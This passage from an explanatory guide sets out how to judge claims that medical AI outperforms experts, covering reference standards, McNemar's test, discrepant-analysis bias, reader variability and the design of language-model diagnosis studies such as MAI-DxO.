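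The AI and the experts should read scans from the same patients, and researchers should not choose those patients by how well either does on them. The FDA accepts test sets with extra cancers or difficult cases, but advises against selecting cases by the software's performance. Selecting by the experts' performance is just as bad, because if researchers fill a test with cancers that radiologists missed in practice, other radiologists will probably miss many of them too, and an ordinary AI will look impressive.

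Researchers also have to decide what patient information to give each side. They can give both sides only the scan, which tests how well each reads an image, or they can give the experts everything they would have at work, which tests whether the AI improves on current practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, neither the radiologists nor the AI had earlier images or the patient's history. This handicapped the radiologists more, because they normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, while an AI designed to read one examination at a time doesn't need them. Either choice is legitimate if researchers claim only what it tests. The same applies to deciding whether physicians may look things up when they are compared with language models.

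The AI's cut-off also has to be fixed before the test. In the German study, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a flag. Afterwards, the researchers worked out that a different rule would have flagged 107 cancers instead of 102. This rule would also have flagged some mammograms that scored 9, and ignored some that scored 10 only because of specks of calcium. They properly reported this as an after-the-fact analysis. Because they had fitted the rule to the cancers that the AI had just missed, the five extra detections don't show that it works, but they do justify testing it on other women.

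The test should exclude anyone whose scans helped to train the AI, even if it would use a different scan. Developers who repeatedly use the same test cases can also gradually tune the AI to them without training on them, because they keep the changes that raise the score. The FDA therefore encourages developers to test each new algorithm on new cases. Those who want to reuse some should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each case appears, log who has access and show the development team only summary results. They should also report accuracy separately for new and reused cases, because much lower accuracy on the new ones suggests that the AI has been tuned to the reused ones.

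### Why the disagreements decide the result

Suppose an AI and an expert each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 1,000 scans, and they agree on 900. Researchers then judge the other 100 by a stronger standard, under which the AI is correct on 65 and the expert on 35.

On the other 900 scans, the AI and the experts are either both right or both wrong, so those scans don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The AI's lead is therefore (65 − 35) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points, whatever the correct answers to those 900 scans are.

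McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the lead. If the AI and the expert were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the AI would win about 50 of the 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Winning 65 is three standard deviations above that. The test statistic is the square of this number, 9, which can also be calculated directly:

(65 − 35)² ÷ (65 + 35) = 9

The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.003. The 95% range for the AI's lead runs from about 1 to 5 points.

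This is also why both sides should read the same scans. Suppose the AI and the expert are both wrong on another 100 scans, so the AI is right on 86.5% and the expert on 83.5%. Testing them on separate sets of 1,000 patients would require twice as many patients and produce weaker evidence. With the same percentages, the probability would be about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The disagreements leave both sides' absolute accuracy unknown, because they contain no information about shared errors:

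| Scans that both got wrong | AI's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Reduction in errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 83.5% | 18% |
| 300 | 66.5% | 63.5% | 8% |

In every row the AI leads by three points, but in the top row it makes about half as many errors as the expert, and in the bottom row both perform poorly. For this reason, the FDA warns that a reference standard applied only to cases where the two tests disagree can show which test is right more often, but not the relative size of the difference. The result also does not carry over to a population in which the disease is more or less common.

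A lead in accuracy can also hide a loss in sensitivity. If 30 of the 100 discordant patients have cancer, the expert might be right about 20 of them and the AI about 10. Among the 70 without cancer, the AI might be right about 55 and the expert about 15. Overall, the AI is right about 65 patients and the expert about 35, but the AI finds 10 fewer cancers. Researchers should therefore run the test separately for people with and without the disease.

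In the German study, the AI flagged 23 cancers that a radiologist missed and missed 8.5 that the radiologist flagged, averaged over ten radiologists. The probability of such a split by chance was about 0.01. Compared with two radiologists, the AI flagged ten cancers that they missed and missed 13 that they flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

McNemar's test gives every cancer the same weight, although some are more dangerous than others. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Of the 13 that it missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found ten, but these numbers are too small to show that the AI is worse at finding them. Still, a study that reported only the 23 and the 8.5 would not have revealed this possible weakness.

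### Checking everyone whom either side flags

To compare sensitivities, researchers must check more than the disagreements, because they also need the number of cancers that both sides found. They can apply the standard to everyone whom either side flagged, as in the earlier biopsy example. They don't need to know the total number of cancers, because it cancels out of the ratio of sensitivities, which was 80 ÷ 70 = 1.14 in that example. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) credits the idea to Schatzkin and colleagues, who showed that it works even when two randomly assigned groups each take a different test.

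In the German study, the AI found 102 cancers, the average radiologist found 88, and two radiologists together found 105. The ratio is therefore 102 ÷ 88 = 1.16 against one radiologist and 102 ÷ 105 = 0.97 against two. The AI's published sensitivity of 88.7% is too high, because the 115 cancers it is based on exclude those that every reader missed. The ratios are more trustworthy but not perfect, because not every flagged woman had further tests. The people at the consensus meeting could see the AI's marks, and they sent only 35% of the women the AI had flagged for further tests, compared with 56% of those the average radiologist had flagged. That may have been good judgement, but if they dismissed a real cancer that only the AI had flagged, the study counted it as a false alarm.

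When the disease is rare, even this efficient design needs many patients. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a 2013 study, was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. This required more than 25,500 women, on the assumption that 0.8% had the condition and 75% would attend follow-up, and would yield only about 150 cases.

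The study may then run short of expert time before it runs short of patients. Van de Ven and colleagues study a design that needs less expert time. Researchers randomly choose whether the AI or the radiologist reads each patient's scan first, and the other reads only the scans that the first reader flagged. If the radiologist flags 65 of the 80 cancers that the AI flags (81%), and the AI flags 65 of the 70 that the radiologist flags (93%), the ratio of the AI's sensitivity to the radiologist's is 93 ÷ 81, which is again 1.14 when calculated from the unrounded percentages. To keep the comparison fair, researchers would have to mix in some unflagged scans, because a radiologist who knows that the AI has flagged every scan will read them differently.

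### Why relabelling only the disagreements inflates the score

Discrepant analysis, the same practice as the discrepancy analysis mentioned earlier, uses the disagreements to correct the expert's labels before scoring the AI again.

The FDA has a worked example with 220 patients. Its new test is the one from the opening section that finds 44 of 51 people with the disease. Here the new test can stand for an AI and the older method for an expert's labels:

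| Who calls the patient ill | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| AI and expert | 40 | 39 |
| AI only | 5 | 5 |
| Expert only | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 171 | 6 |

The AI's diagnosis matches the expert's for 211 of the 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers recheck the nine disagreements with a perfect standard and find that the AI was right in eight and the expert in one. After they correct those eight labels, the AI matches 219 of the 220, or 99.5%. Its apparent sensitivity is now 45 out of 46, or 98%.

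The AI's true sensitivity is 86%. The AI and the expert missed the same six people with the disease and raised a false alarm about the same healthy person. Nobody rechecked these seven cases because the AI and the expert agreed, so the shared errors still count as correct answers. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* confirms that the bias from rechecking only disagreements usually makes a test look better than it is.

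The corrected labels are especially unfair to anyone who took no part in the rechecking. Suppose an AI, a radiologist and a set of expert labels are each wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 scans. The AI learned from similar labels and repeats 50 of the labels' mistakes, while the radiologist's mistakes are independent of both. A perfect standard settles every disagreement between the AI and the labels. This corrects 50 of the labels' mistakes and leaves the 50 the AI shares. Against the corrected labels, the AI scores 95% and the radiologist 86%, although both are right on 90% of scans.

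Researchers can fix this by also rechecking some of the cases where the AI and the experts agreed. A random sample is enough if they scale up the errors they find to cover all the agreements, as they do when they biopsy a sample of patients whom both readers cleared. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from rechecking the disagreements alone, even with a perfect reference standard. It recommends publishing the original table with its labels unchanged and reporting the rechecked results beside it.

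### How much better, or how little worse

A *superiority* test asks whether the AI is better than the experts. A *non-inferiority* test asks whether it is worse by less than a margin chosen in advance, which makes sense if the AI is cheaper or faster. Suppose the protocol allows the AI to be up to five points less accurate:

| 95% range for the AI's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 points | Superior |
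| −2 to 4 points | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| −4 to −1 points | Non-inferior, but less accurate |
| −8 to 4 points | Inconclusive |

Only the top row supports a claim that the AI outperforms experts. It doesn't show that the AI is at least two points better, because the range extends down to one point. If two points is the smallest lead that would matter to patients, researchers should set it as the superiority margin in the protocol. They can test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority on the same data, as long as they planned that order.

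The margin can also be a ratio. Van de Ven and colleagues test whether the ratio of sensitivities exceeds a threshold below 1, such as 0.95, to show non-inferiority, or exceeds 1 to show superiority.

How researchers express the margin can matter as much as its size. If we count every woman without a detected cancer as healthy, the German AI's specificity was 92.6% and the average radiologist's was 94.8%. That gap of about two points would fit within a five-point margin, but it means 322 extra false alarms, an increase of 40%. A claim of superior sensitivity therefore needs a limit on false alarms that suits the clinic where the AI will be used.

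Errors in the labels usually shrink the measured difference between the AI and the experts. This can hide an AI's superiority, but it also makes non-inferiority easier to show. The expert label in the earlier example reduced every difference in Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) to 62% of its true size. With that label, an AI that is really seven points worse than the experts on this index would appear only about four points worse, and could meet a five-point non-inferiority margin.

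### Which expert to beat

A study needs enough readers as well as enough patients. Suppose six radiologists score 78%, 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88% on a test, and the AI scores 86%. The AI is three points above their average of 83%, but another six radiologists would have a different average. Judging by how much these six differ, the average for all radiologists like them could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 87%, so the AI might be no better than radiologists in general. Adding patients would barely narrow this range. With 24 radiologists and the same spread of scores, the range would be 81% to 85%, and the AI's score would be above it.

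The FDA recommends a *multiple reader multiple case* analysis, which allows for variation between readers as well as between patients. In the most efficient version, every reader reads every case. The FDA also warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent everyone who does the job. The PI-CAI and PANORAMA studies, with more than 60 radiologists each, are unusually strong in this respect.

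Averaging the experts' sensitivities and specificities can make an AI look better than the experts when it is only as good. Two radiologists may be equally skilled but differ in how readily they flag a patient. For example, a cautious one might have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%, while one who flags fewer patients has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. Both pairs lie on the same ROC curve if the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The radiologists' average is a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 83%. But an AI with the same skill, set to a specificity of 83%, has a sensitivity of 85%. The 13-point difference arises only because the ROC curve bends, which puts the average of two points on the curve below it. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the AI with each radiologist at that radiologist's own specificity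 and then averaging the differences, or by comparing areas under the curve.

To test the stronger claim that an AI is better than the best expert, researchers should use one set of cases to identify the best expert and another to compare that expert with the AI. If they use the same cases for both, luck can inflate the best expert's score. For example, if 20 radiologists are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the top scorer on a test of 200 scans will get about 90% by luck. An AI with an accuracy of 88% would probably score lower, even though it is better than all of them.

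A hospital considering an AI needs to know whether it is better than the people or process it would replace, so for most decisions the best expert is the wrong comparator. In German breast screening, the right comparator is two radiologists and a consensus meeting, while in a clinic without specialists it may be a general practitioner.

### Reading in a test and reading in a clinic

Doctors may behave differently in a test because they know that no patient depends on their answer, and they may notice that far more of the patients are ill than usual. A radiologist who normally sees a few cancers in 1,000 mammograms might flag more scans after finding ten cancers in the first 50. An AI with a fixed cut-off treats each scan the same however many cancers the test contains, so the change affects only the radiologist's results. The FDA calls this context bias and warns that it can distort sensitivity,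 specificity and the area under the ROC curve.

Adding extra cancers to the test set also makes its positive predictive values meaningless for clinical practice. Researchers have to recalculate them using the share of clinic patients who have the disease.

Doctors who read the same scans twice, once with the AI's help and once without, may remember some cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the gap was six weeks, and the researchers did not tell the radiologists what proportion of the women had cancer.

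Testing the AI during ordinary care avoids most of these problems. The FDA lists this kind of field test as an option, but notes that it may be impractical for a rare disease because it needs so many patients. Researchers can instead compare the AI with the opinions that doctors recorded in past routine care, although those opinions may have determined who had a biopsy. In PI-CAI, the AI did better than the experts in the reading test but only tied with the routine readings, so researchers who run only a reading test should limit their claim to reading tests.

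### Judging a published claim

Two current tools help readers examine a study of this kind, the STARD-AI reporting standard and the QUADAS-3 tool for judging bias. Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI in September 2025. For AI that predicts whether someone will develop a condition later, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* points to TRIPOD-AI instead. Bias has a separate tool because a study can report everything and still be biased. The University of Bristol recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, in place of QUADAS-2.

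With QUADAS-3, reviewers imagine the ideal trial and compare the real one with it. They also rate each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. Separate ratings suit comparisons between AI and experts because a paper may contain a sound ratio of sensitivities and an inflated absolute sensitivity, as the German study does.

The FDA's 2007 guidance on reference standards ranks the options. Researchers should use a reference standard on every patient if they can. If that is impractical, they should use it on a suitable subset and correct for the patients left out. If no reference standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one without using the new test's results. If that is impossible, the study should report agreement rather than accuracy.

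The following questions apply these sources to a claim that an AI outperforms experts:

1. Does the claim name the experts, task and patients, and are those experts the ones the AI would replace?
2. Did the correct answers come from something better than the experts' own reading, and from people who were not among the readers?
3. Did both sides read the same patients' scans, and does the claim reflect what each side was allowed to know?
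4. Did the researchers fix the cut-off, the margin and the analysis before they saw the results?
5. Had the developers used any of the test patients before, for training or for earlier tests?
6. Who received the reference standard? If only the disagreements did, did the researchers leave the labels alone?
7. Do the results give sensitivity and specificity separately, with ranges that allow for variation between readers as well as patients?
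8. Were the experts working normally, or did they know that it was a test?

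## Judging claims about language models that diagnose

Most of the AI systems discussed so far answer a yes-or-no question or pick a grade from a short scale. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a patient's history in ordinary prose and write a diagnosis in its own words. If it writes "bacterial endocarditis" and the reference standard is "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", a marker, which can be a person or a program, has to decide whether the answer counts as correct. A study therefore needs both a correct diagnosis for each patient and a marker, and errors in either can favour the AI or the experts.

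With free-text answers, an AI and a doctor can also name different diseases and both be wrong, which can't happen when they disagree about whether a patient has cancer.

### How Microsoft turned published cases into a test

Microsoft made one of the strongest claims of this kind on October 22, 2026, when *Science* published its study of the MAI-DxO system. The company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO gave the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

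A preprint from the year before, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers built the test from the journal's cases:

1. The physician or AI first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whom antibiotics have not helped.
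2. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. They can ask and order as often as they like but can commit only once.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case, including the final diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when someone asks for it, turns down vague requests and does not interpret results.
4. A second language model, the Judge, compares the answer with the published diagnosis and marks it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct.

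MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model simulate a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The preprint's main results came from running these instructions on OpenAI's o3 model.

The original doctors had not ordered every test that a participant might request. At first the Gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available", but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent realistic results that fitted the rest of the case. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

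A language model might also have been trained on the published cases. The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden from the development team, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memorization is unlikely to explain its score in the preprint. Newer models may have been trained on those 56 cases too, so the same check may not work for them.

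### Who marks the answers

Physicians wrote the Judge's marking scheme. It covers the disease, its cause, its site in the body and how specific the answer is. An answer gets a 4 if the main disease is right and a missing detail would not change treatment much. It gets a 3 if an error would change the tests or the outlook. The line between 3 and 4 works like the cut-off of a scan-reading AI, since moving it changes everyone's score.

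To check the Judge, physicians at Microsoft marked 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the human participants'. They disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict in four of those. Even if all five had been errors in the AI's favour, correcting them would lower its score on those cases by only nine points, and it led the human participants by 60.

Marking errors matter more when the lead is small. A marker can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose an AI and a group of doctors are both right in 60% of cases, and the marker accepts 95% of right answers from either. If it also accepts 5% of the doctors' wrong answers and 20% of the AI's, the doctors score 59% and the AI 65%. The six-point lead comes entirely from the marking. If the marker's error rates were the same for both, they would only shrink a real difference, much as independent label errors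 do.

A marker might be more lenient with the AI because the AI writes longer answers or phrases them the way the marker would. In the preprint, the Judge ran on o3, the same model that powered MAI-DxO. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that orders tests and prescribes drugs in a simulated hospital record system. In the paper's peer review file, a referee points out that the automated markers also came from the same model family as the agent and might favour its style. The referee suggests having physicians re-mark 10 to 20% of the treatment decisions, or using another company's model as the marker.

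The physicians who re-mark a sample should not know whose answers they are reading, and researchers should report the marker's error rate separately for the AI and the humans. Nori and colleagues reported that the Judge's agreement with physicians was 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the humans', on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is weak evidence of uneven marking, because the samples were small and the scale gives lower values when nearly all answers are correct.

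Scores also depend on how many diagnoses each side may offer. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes eight comparisons between physicians and AI. In one, by Tu and colleagues, a Google system and 20 primary care physicians used text chat to interview actors playing patients. The AI's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the physicians' in 66%. When a correct answer anywhere in the first three diagnoses counted, the figures were 90% and 76%. If the AI had been allowed three diagnoses and the physicians only one, its lead would have been 24 points instead of 12.

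### How the physicians' working conditions changed the result

The preprint reported a bigger lead for MAI-DxO than the later comparison with physicians who had references, mainly because the physicians in the preprint could not look anything up:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025 preprint) | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
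| Hard cases, textbooks and online references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban physicians from looking things up in 2025. The cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answer, and some search engines also display diagnoses written by AI. But doctors do look things up in practice, and allowing references in the 2026 study cut the AI's lead by nearly a quarter, from 61 points to 47.

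The 21 physicians in the preprint practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. In practice, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. According to EconoTimes, the 2026 study didn't include specialist teams either.

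Nori and colleagues ask whether such an AI should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. In this test, MAI-DxO could never beat the team, because the published diagnosis, which counts as the correct answer, is the one that the hospital's doctors reached. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses hard written cases better than a generalist working alone, but they can't show that it is better than the doctors who solved those cases.

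The choice of doctors for comparison also affected the AI's lead in Ferber and colleagues' study. The first version compared the agent with four trainee doctors and two specialists, and the referees objected that this group did not represent the doctors who usually handle such cases. The published version adds four board-certified physicians. On the same 311 cases, the AI was right in 87.8%, the mixed group in 71.1% and the board-certified physicians in 78.1%. The lead therefore fell from 17 points to 10, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0003). One referee had asked for board-certified emergency physicians, but the comment in *Nature Medicine* lists the ten physicians' fields as internal medicine, radiology, and blood diseases and cancer.

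### Where the correct diagnosis came from

The *New England Journal* cases have the strongest reference standard of the three studies. They are records of clinicopathological conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where traditionally one doctor reasons through a case in front of colleagues and a pathologist then presents the tissue or laboratory result that settled it. That result doesn't depend on the opinions of the physicians Microsoft tested. In many cases it is also a check on the treating doctors, although the pathologist usually works at the same hospital.

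But the conferences have to end with an answer, so they rarely include patients whose illness nobody could explain. An AI that could diagnose cases a whole hospital could not solve would have little chance to show it.

The invented test results add a subtler bias. Suppose the published diagnosis is wrong, and the AI orders the test that would confirm the true disease. If the original doctors never ordered that test, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the published case, which will probably be negative. The AI then has to abandon the correct diagnosis or be marked wrong. This should be rare in cases where a tissue sample confirmed the diagnosis, but it would matter more in ordinary hospital records.

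Microsoft's second set comes from such records, held in MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised patient records. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these cases on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries, the notes that hospitals write when patients leave. A discharge summary contains the treating doctors' conclusion, which may rest on a scan, a blood culture or the patient's improvement on antibiotics.

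Ferber and colleagues used 574 MIMIC cases, each with one of eight conditions. A language model played the patient, using only the history in the record. The correct answer was the diagnosis code the hospital recorded at discharge. The AI matched it in 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 77.6% of urinary infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. The physicians also did comparatively badly on the two infections.

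Those two may be harder to diagnose, but errors in the labels would produce the same pattern. Surgeons usually remove an inflamed appendix, and a pathologist can then examine it. A pneumonia diagnosis often remains a judgement based on symptoms and a hazy X-ray. If the treating doctors wrongly recorded pneumonia in a tenth of those cases, an AI that recognised all of these errors would score at most 90% on them.

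The researchers acknowledge that a single label can misrepresent accuracy. In the supplement, Kather (2026) adds that the treating doctors may have relied on things they noticed but never wrote down. As remedies, the researchers removed a very small number of cases whose records lacked essential evidence, and had physicians work through the cases under the same conditions as the AI. The second remedy makes the comparison fairer, but neither checks whether the recorded diagnosis was right.

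One referee proposed that a panel of independent emergency physicians diagnose some of the patients using only the information available on arrival. This would show what a good doctor could reasonably have concluded then, but it would be a poor way to find out what was wrong with the patients, because the panel would know less than the doctors who wrote the discharge diagnoses. To check those diagnoses, outside experts would need the whole record, including what happened after the patients went home.

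The third study, by Brodeur and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in April 2026. It used cases of real emergency patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded the diagnoses at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission. At triage, the first of these, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians.

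That is about 51 patients against 42. By McNemar's test, a lead of nine is convincing only if exactly one side was right in no more than about 20 cases. The model also worked from text alone, so it could not see how ill a patient looked, as a doctor at the bedside can. A doctor giving a second opinion from the record has the same limitation.

For patients like these, the correct answer has to come from what their doctors eventually found, unless someone not involved in the case reviews it. The later findings are a better guide than anyone's opinion at triage. But if the doctors settled on the wrong disease and never discovered their mistake, a model that named the right one would be marked wrong.

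The emergency cases in all three studies also appear to come from one hospital. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collection's emergency records cover about 425,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. If doctors there tend to record pneumonia too readily, that habit could affect all three comparisons, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

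Two of the test sets also lack patients with nothing seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues say that nobody in the *New England Journal* cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. Everyone in Ferber and colleagues' study had one of the eight conditions and needed admission to hospital. "Accuracy" in such a test is closer to sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten have a rare, serious disease. The AI recognises the disease in eight of the ten and the doctors in four, but the AI also wrongly suggests a serious disease for 5% of the others, compared with 1% for the doctors. A test made up of only the ten ill patients would show the AI ahead by 80% to 40%, but would leave out the roughly 40 extra people whom the AI sent for unnecessary tests.

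### When the question is what to do next

Management, which covers choosing tests, treatments and follow-up, is harder to score than diagnosis. A later scan may show whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. But the patient's outcome doesn't show whether the treatment plan was the best one, because the patient receives only one plan and might have recovered faster on another.

Researchers therefore often ask physicians to write down what a good answer should contain. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark by Hicks and colleagues, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and an AI. Physicians wrote, reviewed and finalized a separate marking scheme for each task. According to the summary in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, 190 physicians from 26 specialties contributed.

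Experts who write a marking scheme, like a panel of specialists, can set a higher standard than a busy doctor meets, so an AI can outscore ordinary physicians. But the scheme can't show that the AI is better than the experts who wrote it. If the AI proposes a better treatment that none of them thought of, it gets no credit, and it may lose marks for leaving out the one they listed.

Marking schemes also reward writing things down. In the first version of Ferber and colleagues' study, the AI scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1% at prescribing the drugs that patients already took at home. Physicians often wrote "continue home meds", which is normal practice but earned no credit. The published version gives that phrase full credit, but the board-certified group still scored only 12.5% and the mixed group 18.1%, compared with 95.2% for the AI.

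Kather attributes most of the remaining difference to emergency department doctors dealing with the urgent problem first and often leaving the full list of drugs for later. According to the supplement, this result does not prove the AI's clinical superiority. The same doubt applies to any scoring scheme with a long checklist. If a good plan has ten parts, and a doctor would carry out eight but writes down only the four that a colleague couldn't guess, the doctor scores 40%.

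The standard can also be what the original doctors did. Judged against the hospital's records, the AI in Ferber and colleagues' study requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. One referee noted that nobody knew whether the recorded care had been ideal. Another noted that the scoring in the first version didn't penalize ordering too many procedures. Without a penalty, an AI that orders more of everything will match more of what the hospital did.

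Clinical guidelines are often a better standard than expert opinion, because many of their recommendations rest on randomised trials that measured patient outcomes. A guideline that only records what a committee agreed is itself expert opinion. According to Nature Asia, a Google system called AMIE matched physicians at planning treatment overall and did better at following guidelines. Where a trial supports the guideline, following it more closely is evidence of better care for the average patient, but weaker evidence for a patient with three diseases and a separate guideline for each.

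These differences make scores for management hard to compare. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 35.7% on five written cases and GPT-4 scored 43.7%. In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, physicians scored 34% and o1 scored 89%. The newer model is probably better, but the cases and marking also differed, so the difference between 43.7% and 89% doesn't measure the improvement.

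### Whether it matters that the studies were simulations

In 2026, the American Medical Association objected to a *JAMA* article by Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues on the grounds that the studies it cited were simulations. The comment in *Nature Medicine* supports the factual part of this objection: most comparisons of language models with clinicians use simulated or tidied-up cases, and they don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The AI won all eight comparisons in the comment's summary, which describes only Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment as a real-world study. Even in that experiment, the patients had already been treated, and the AI's answers did not affect anyone's care.

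But a simulation can have more reliable correct answers than a study closer to ordinary practice. In the test built on the *New England Journal* cases, physicians type into a chat window and a language model plays the patient, yet the diagnoses are among the best established in medicine. The emergency records are more realistic, but their diagnoses are less certain. Moving from simulated to real patients would answer the Association's objection but could leave researchers with a weaker reference standard.

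Simulation mostly affects the physicians being compared with the AI and the information they get. They can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and they have little practice at diagnosing by text chat. An AI loses less because it works in text anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that a 47-point lead would carry over to a clinic, but not to think that the physicians' wrong answers were right. Those answers didn't match a diagnosis that, in many cases, a pathologist had confirmed.

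The two questions are harder to separate for management. To show whose plan was better, researchers would have to assign patients at random to the AI's plan or the doctors' plan and compare the results. Using real patients would not be enough if the same physicians still wrote the marking scheme.

### Testing for superiority

Many current benchmarks could not detect a model that was better than the experts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists nine, and at least six take their correct answers from what clinicians wrote or how they rated the options:

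| Benchmark | What an answer is scored against |
|---|---|
| ReXrank | Radiologists' reports on the same chest X-rays |
| HealthBench | Marking schemes written by physicians |
| HealthBench Professional | Marking schemes that physicians wrote and reviewed |
| SCT-Bench | The spread of answers from a panel of experts |
| NOHARM | Specialists' ratings of benefit and harm |
| MedHELM | Criteria set by experts |

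These benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses. SCT-Bench tests how well a model judges the effect of new information on the likelihood of a diagnosis, and a model that gets nearly full marks on multiple-choice medical questions may still do badly on it. NOHARM found that some models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. But a model that weighed new evidence better than the panel would lose marks on SCT-Bench for each answer the panel didn't share. On ReXrank, a model would score lower for correctly mentioning a tumour missing from the radiologist's report.

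Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients, instead of simulated ones, will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. If the physicians' assessments served as the correct answers, the study could measure only how closely MAI-DxO agreed with them. To show that either was better, the researchers would have to find out later what was wrong with the patients.

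Suppose 1,000 patients take part, and the AI and the physicians name different diseases for 200 of them. If the physicians' answers are the standard, the AI is counted as wrong about all 200. If the researchers instead follow these patients for six months, scans, cultures and biopsies might settle 120 of the cases. Suppose the AI is right about 60, the physicians about 35 and neither about 25, which don't affect the comparison. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in 100 times, so this would be good evidence that the AI is better on the cases that can be settled.

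The tests would have to look for both suspected diseases, or verification bias would favour the physicians. The people interpreting the results should not be involved in the patients' care or know which diagnosis came from the AI. The researchers should also follow a random sample of the 800 patients on whom the AI and the physicians agreed.

The other 80 disagreements might never be settled, because many people recover before anyone discovers what they had. The researchers should report these cases separately. If they asked a panel of physicians to choose the more likely diagnosis, the results would look complete, but physicians' opinion would again be treated as the correct answer for those 80 patients.

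## What remains to be checked once the AI is more accurate

Suppose a study avoids all these problems and shows that an AI is, on average, more accurate than the doctors it would replace. The average could still hide rare but dangerous mistakes, and it describes only the hospitals and years that the researchers studied. A hospital would still need to find out several things:

| Open question | How to check it |
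|---|---|
| Are the AI's mistakes more dangerous than the doctors'? | Count each side's errors by severity |
| Is it also better here, and for every group of patients? | Run it alongside the local doctors before relying on it, and report each group separately |
| Do patients benefit from the extra disease it finds? | Compare these patients with those in past treatment trials, or run a new trial |
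| Does it stay accurate? | Test a random sample of the patients it clears, and look for the rest in disease registers |
| Did it have the right information, and was it looking for the right disease? | Have a person check the input and the question |

### Minor mistakes and dangerous ones

Suppose doctors make 100 errors in 1,000 patients, 95 of them minor and five severe. An AI makes 60 errors on the same patients, 45 of them minor and 15 severe. If one severe error does as much harm as 24 minor ones, the doctors' errors add up to 95 + 5 × 24 = 215 units of harm and the AI's to 45 + 15 × 24 = 405. The AI makes 40% fewer errors but does nearly twice the harm. This result depends on the weight, because the AI does more harm only if a severe error is worse than five minor ones.

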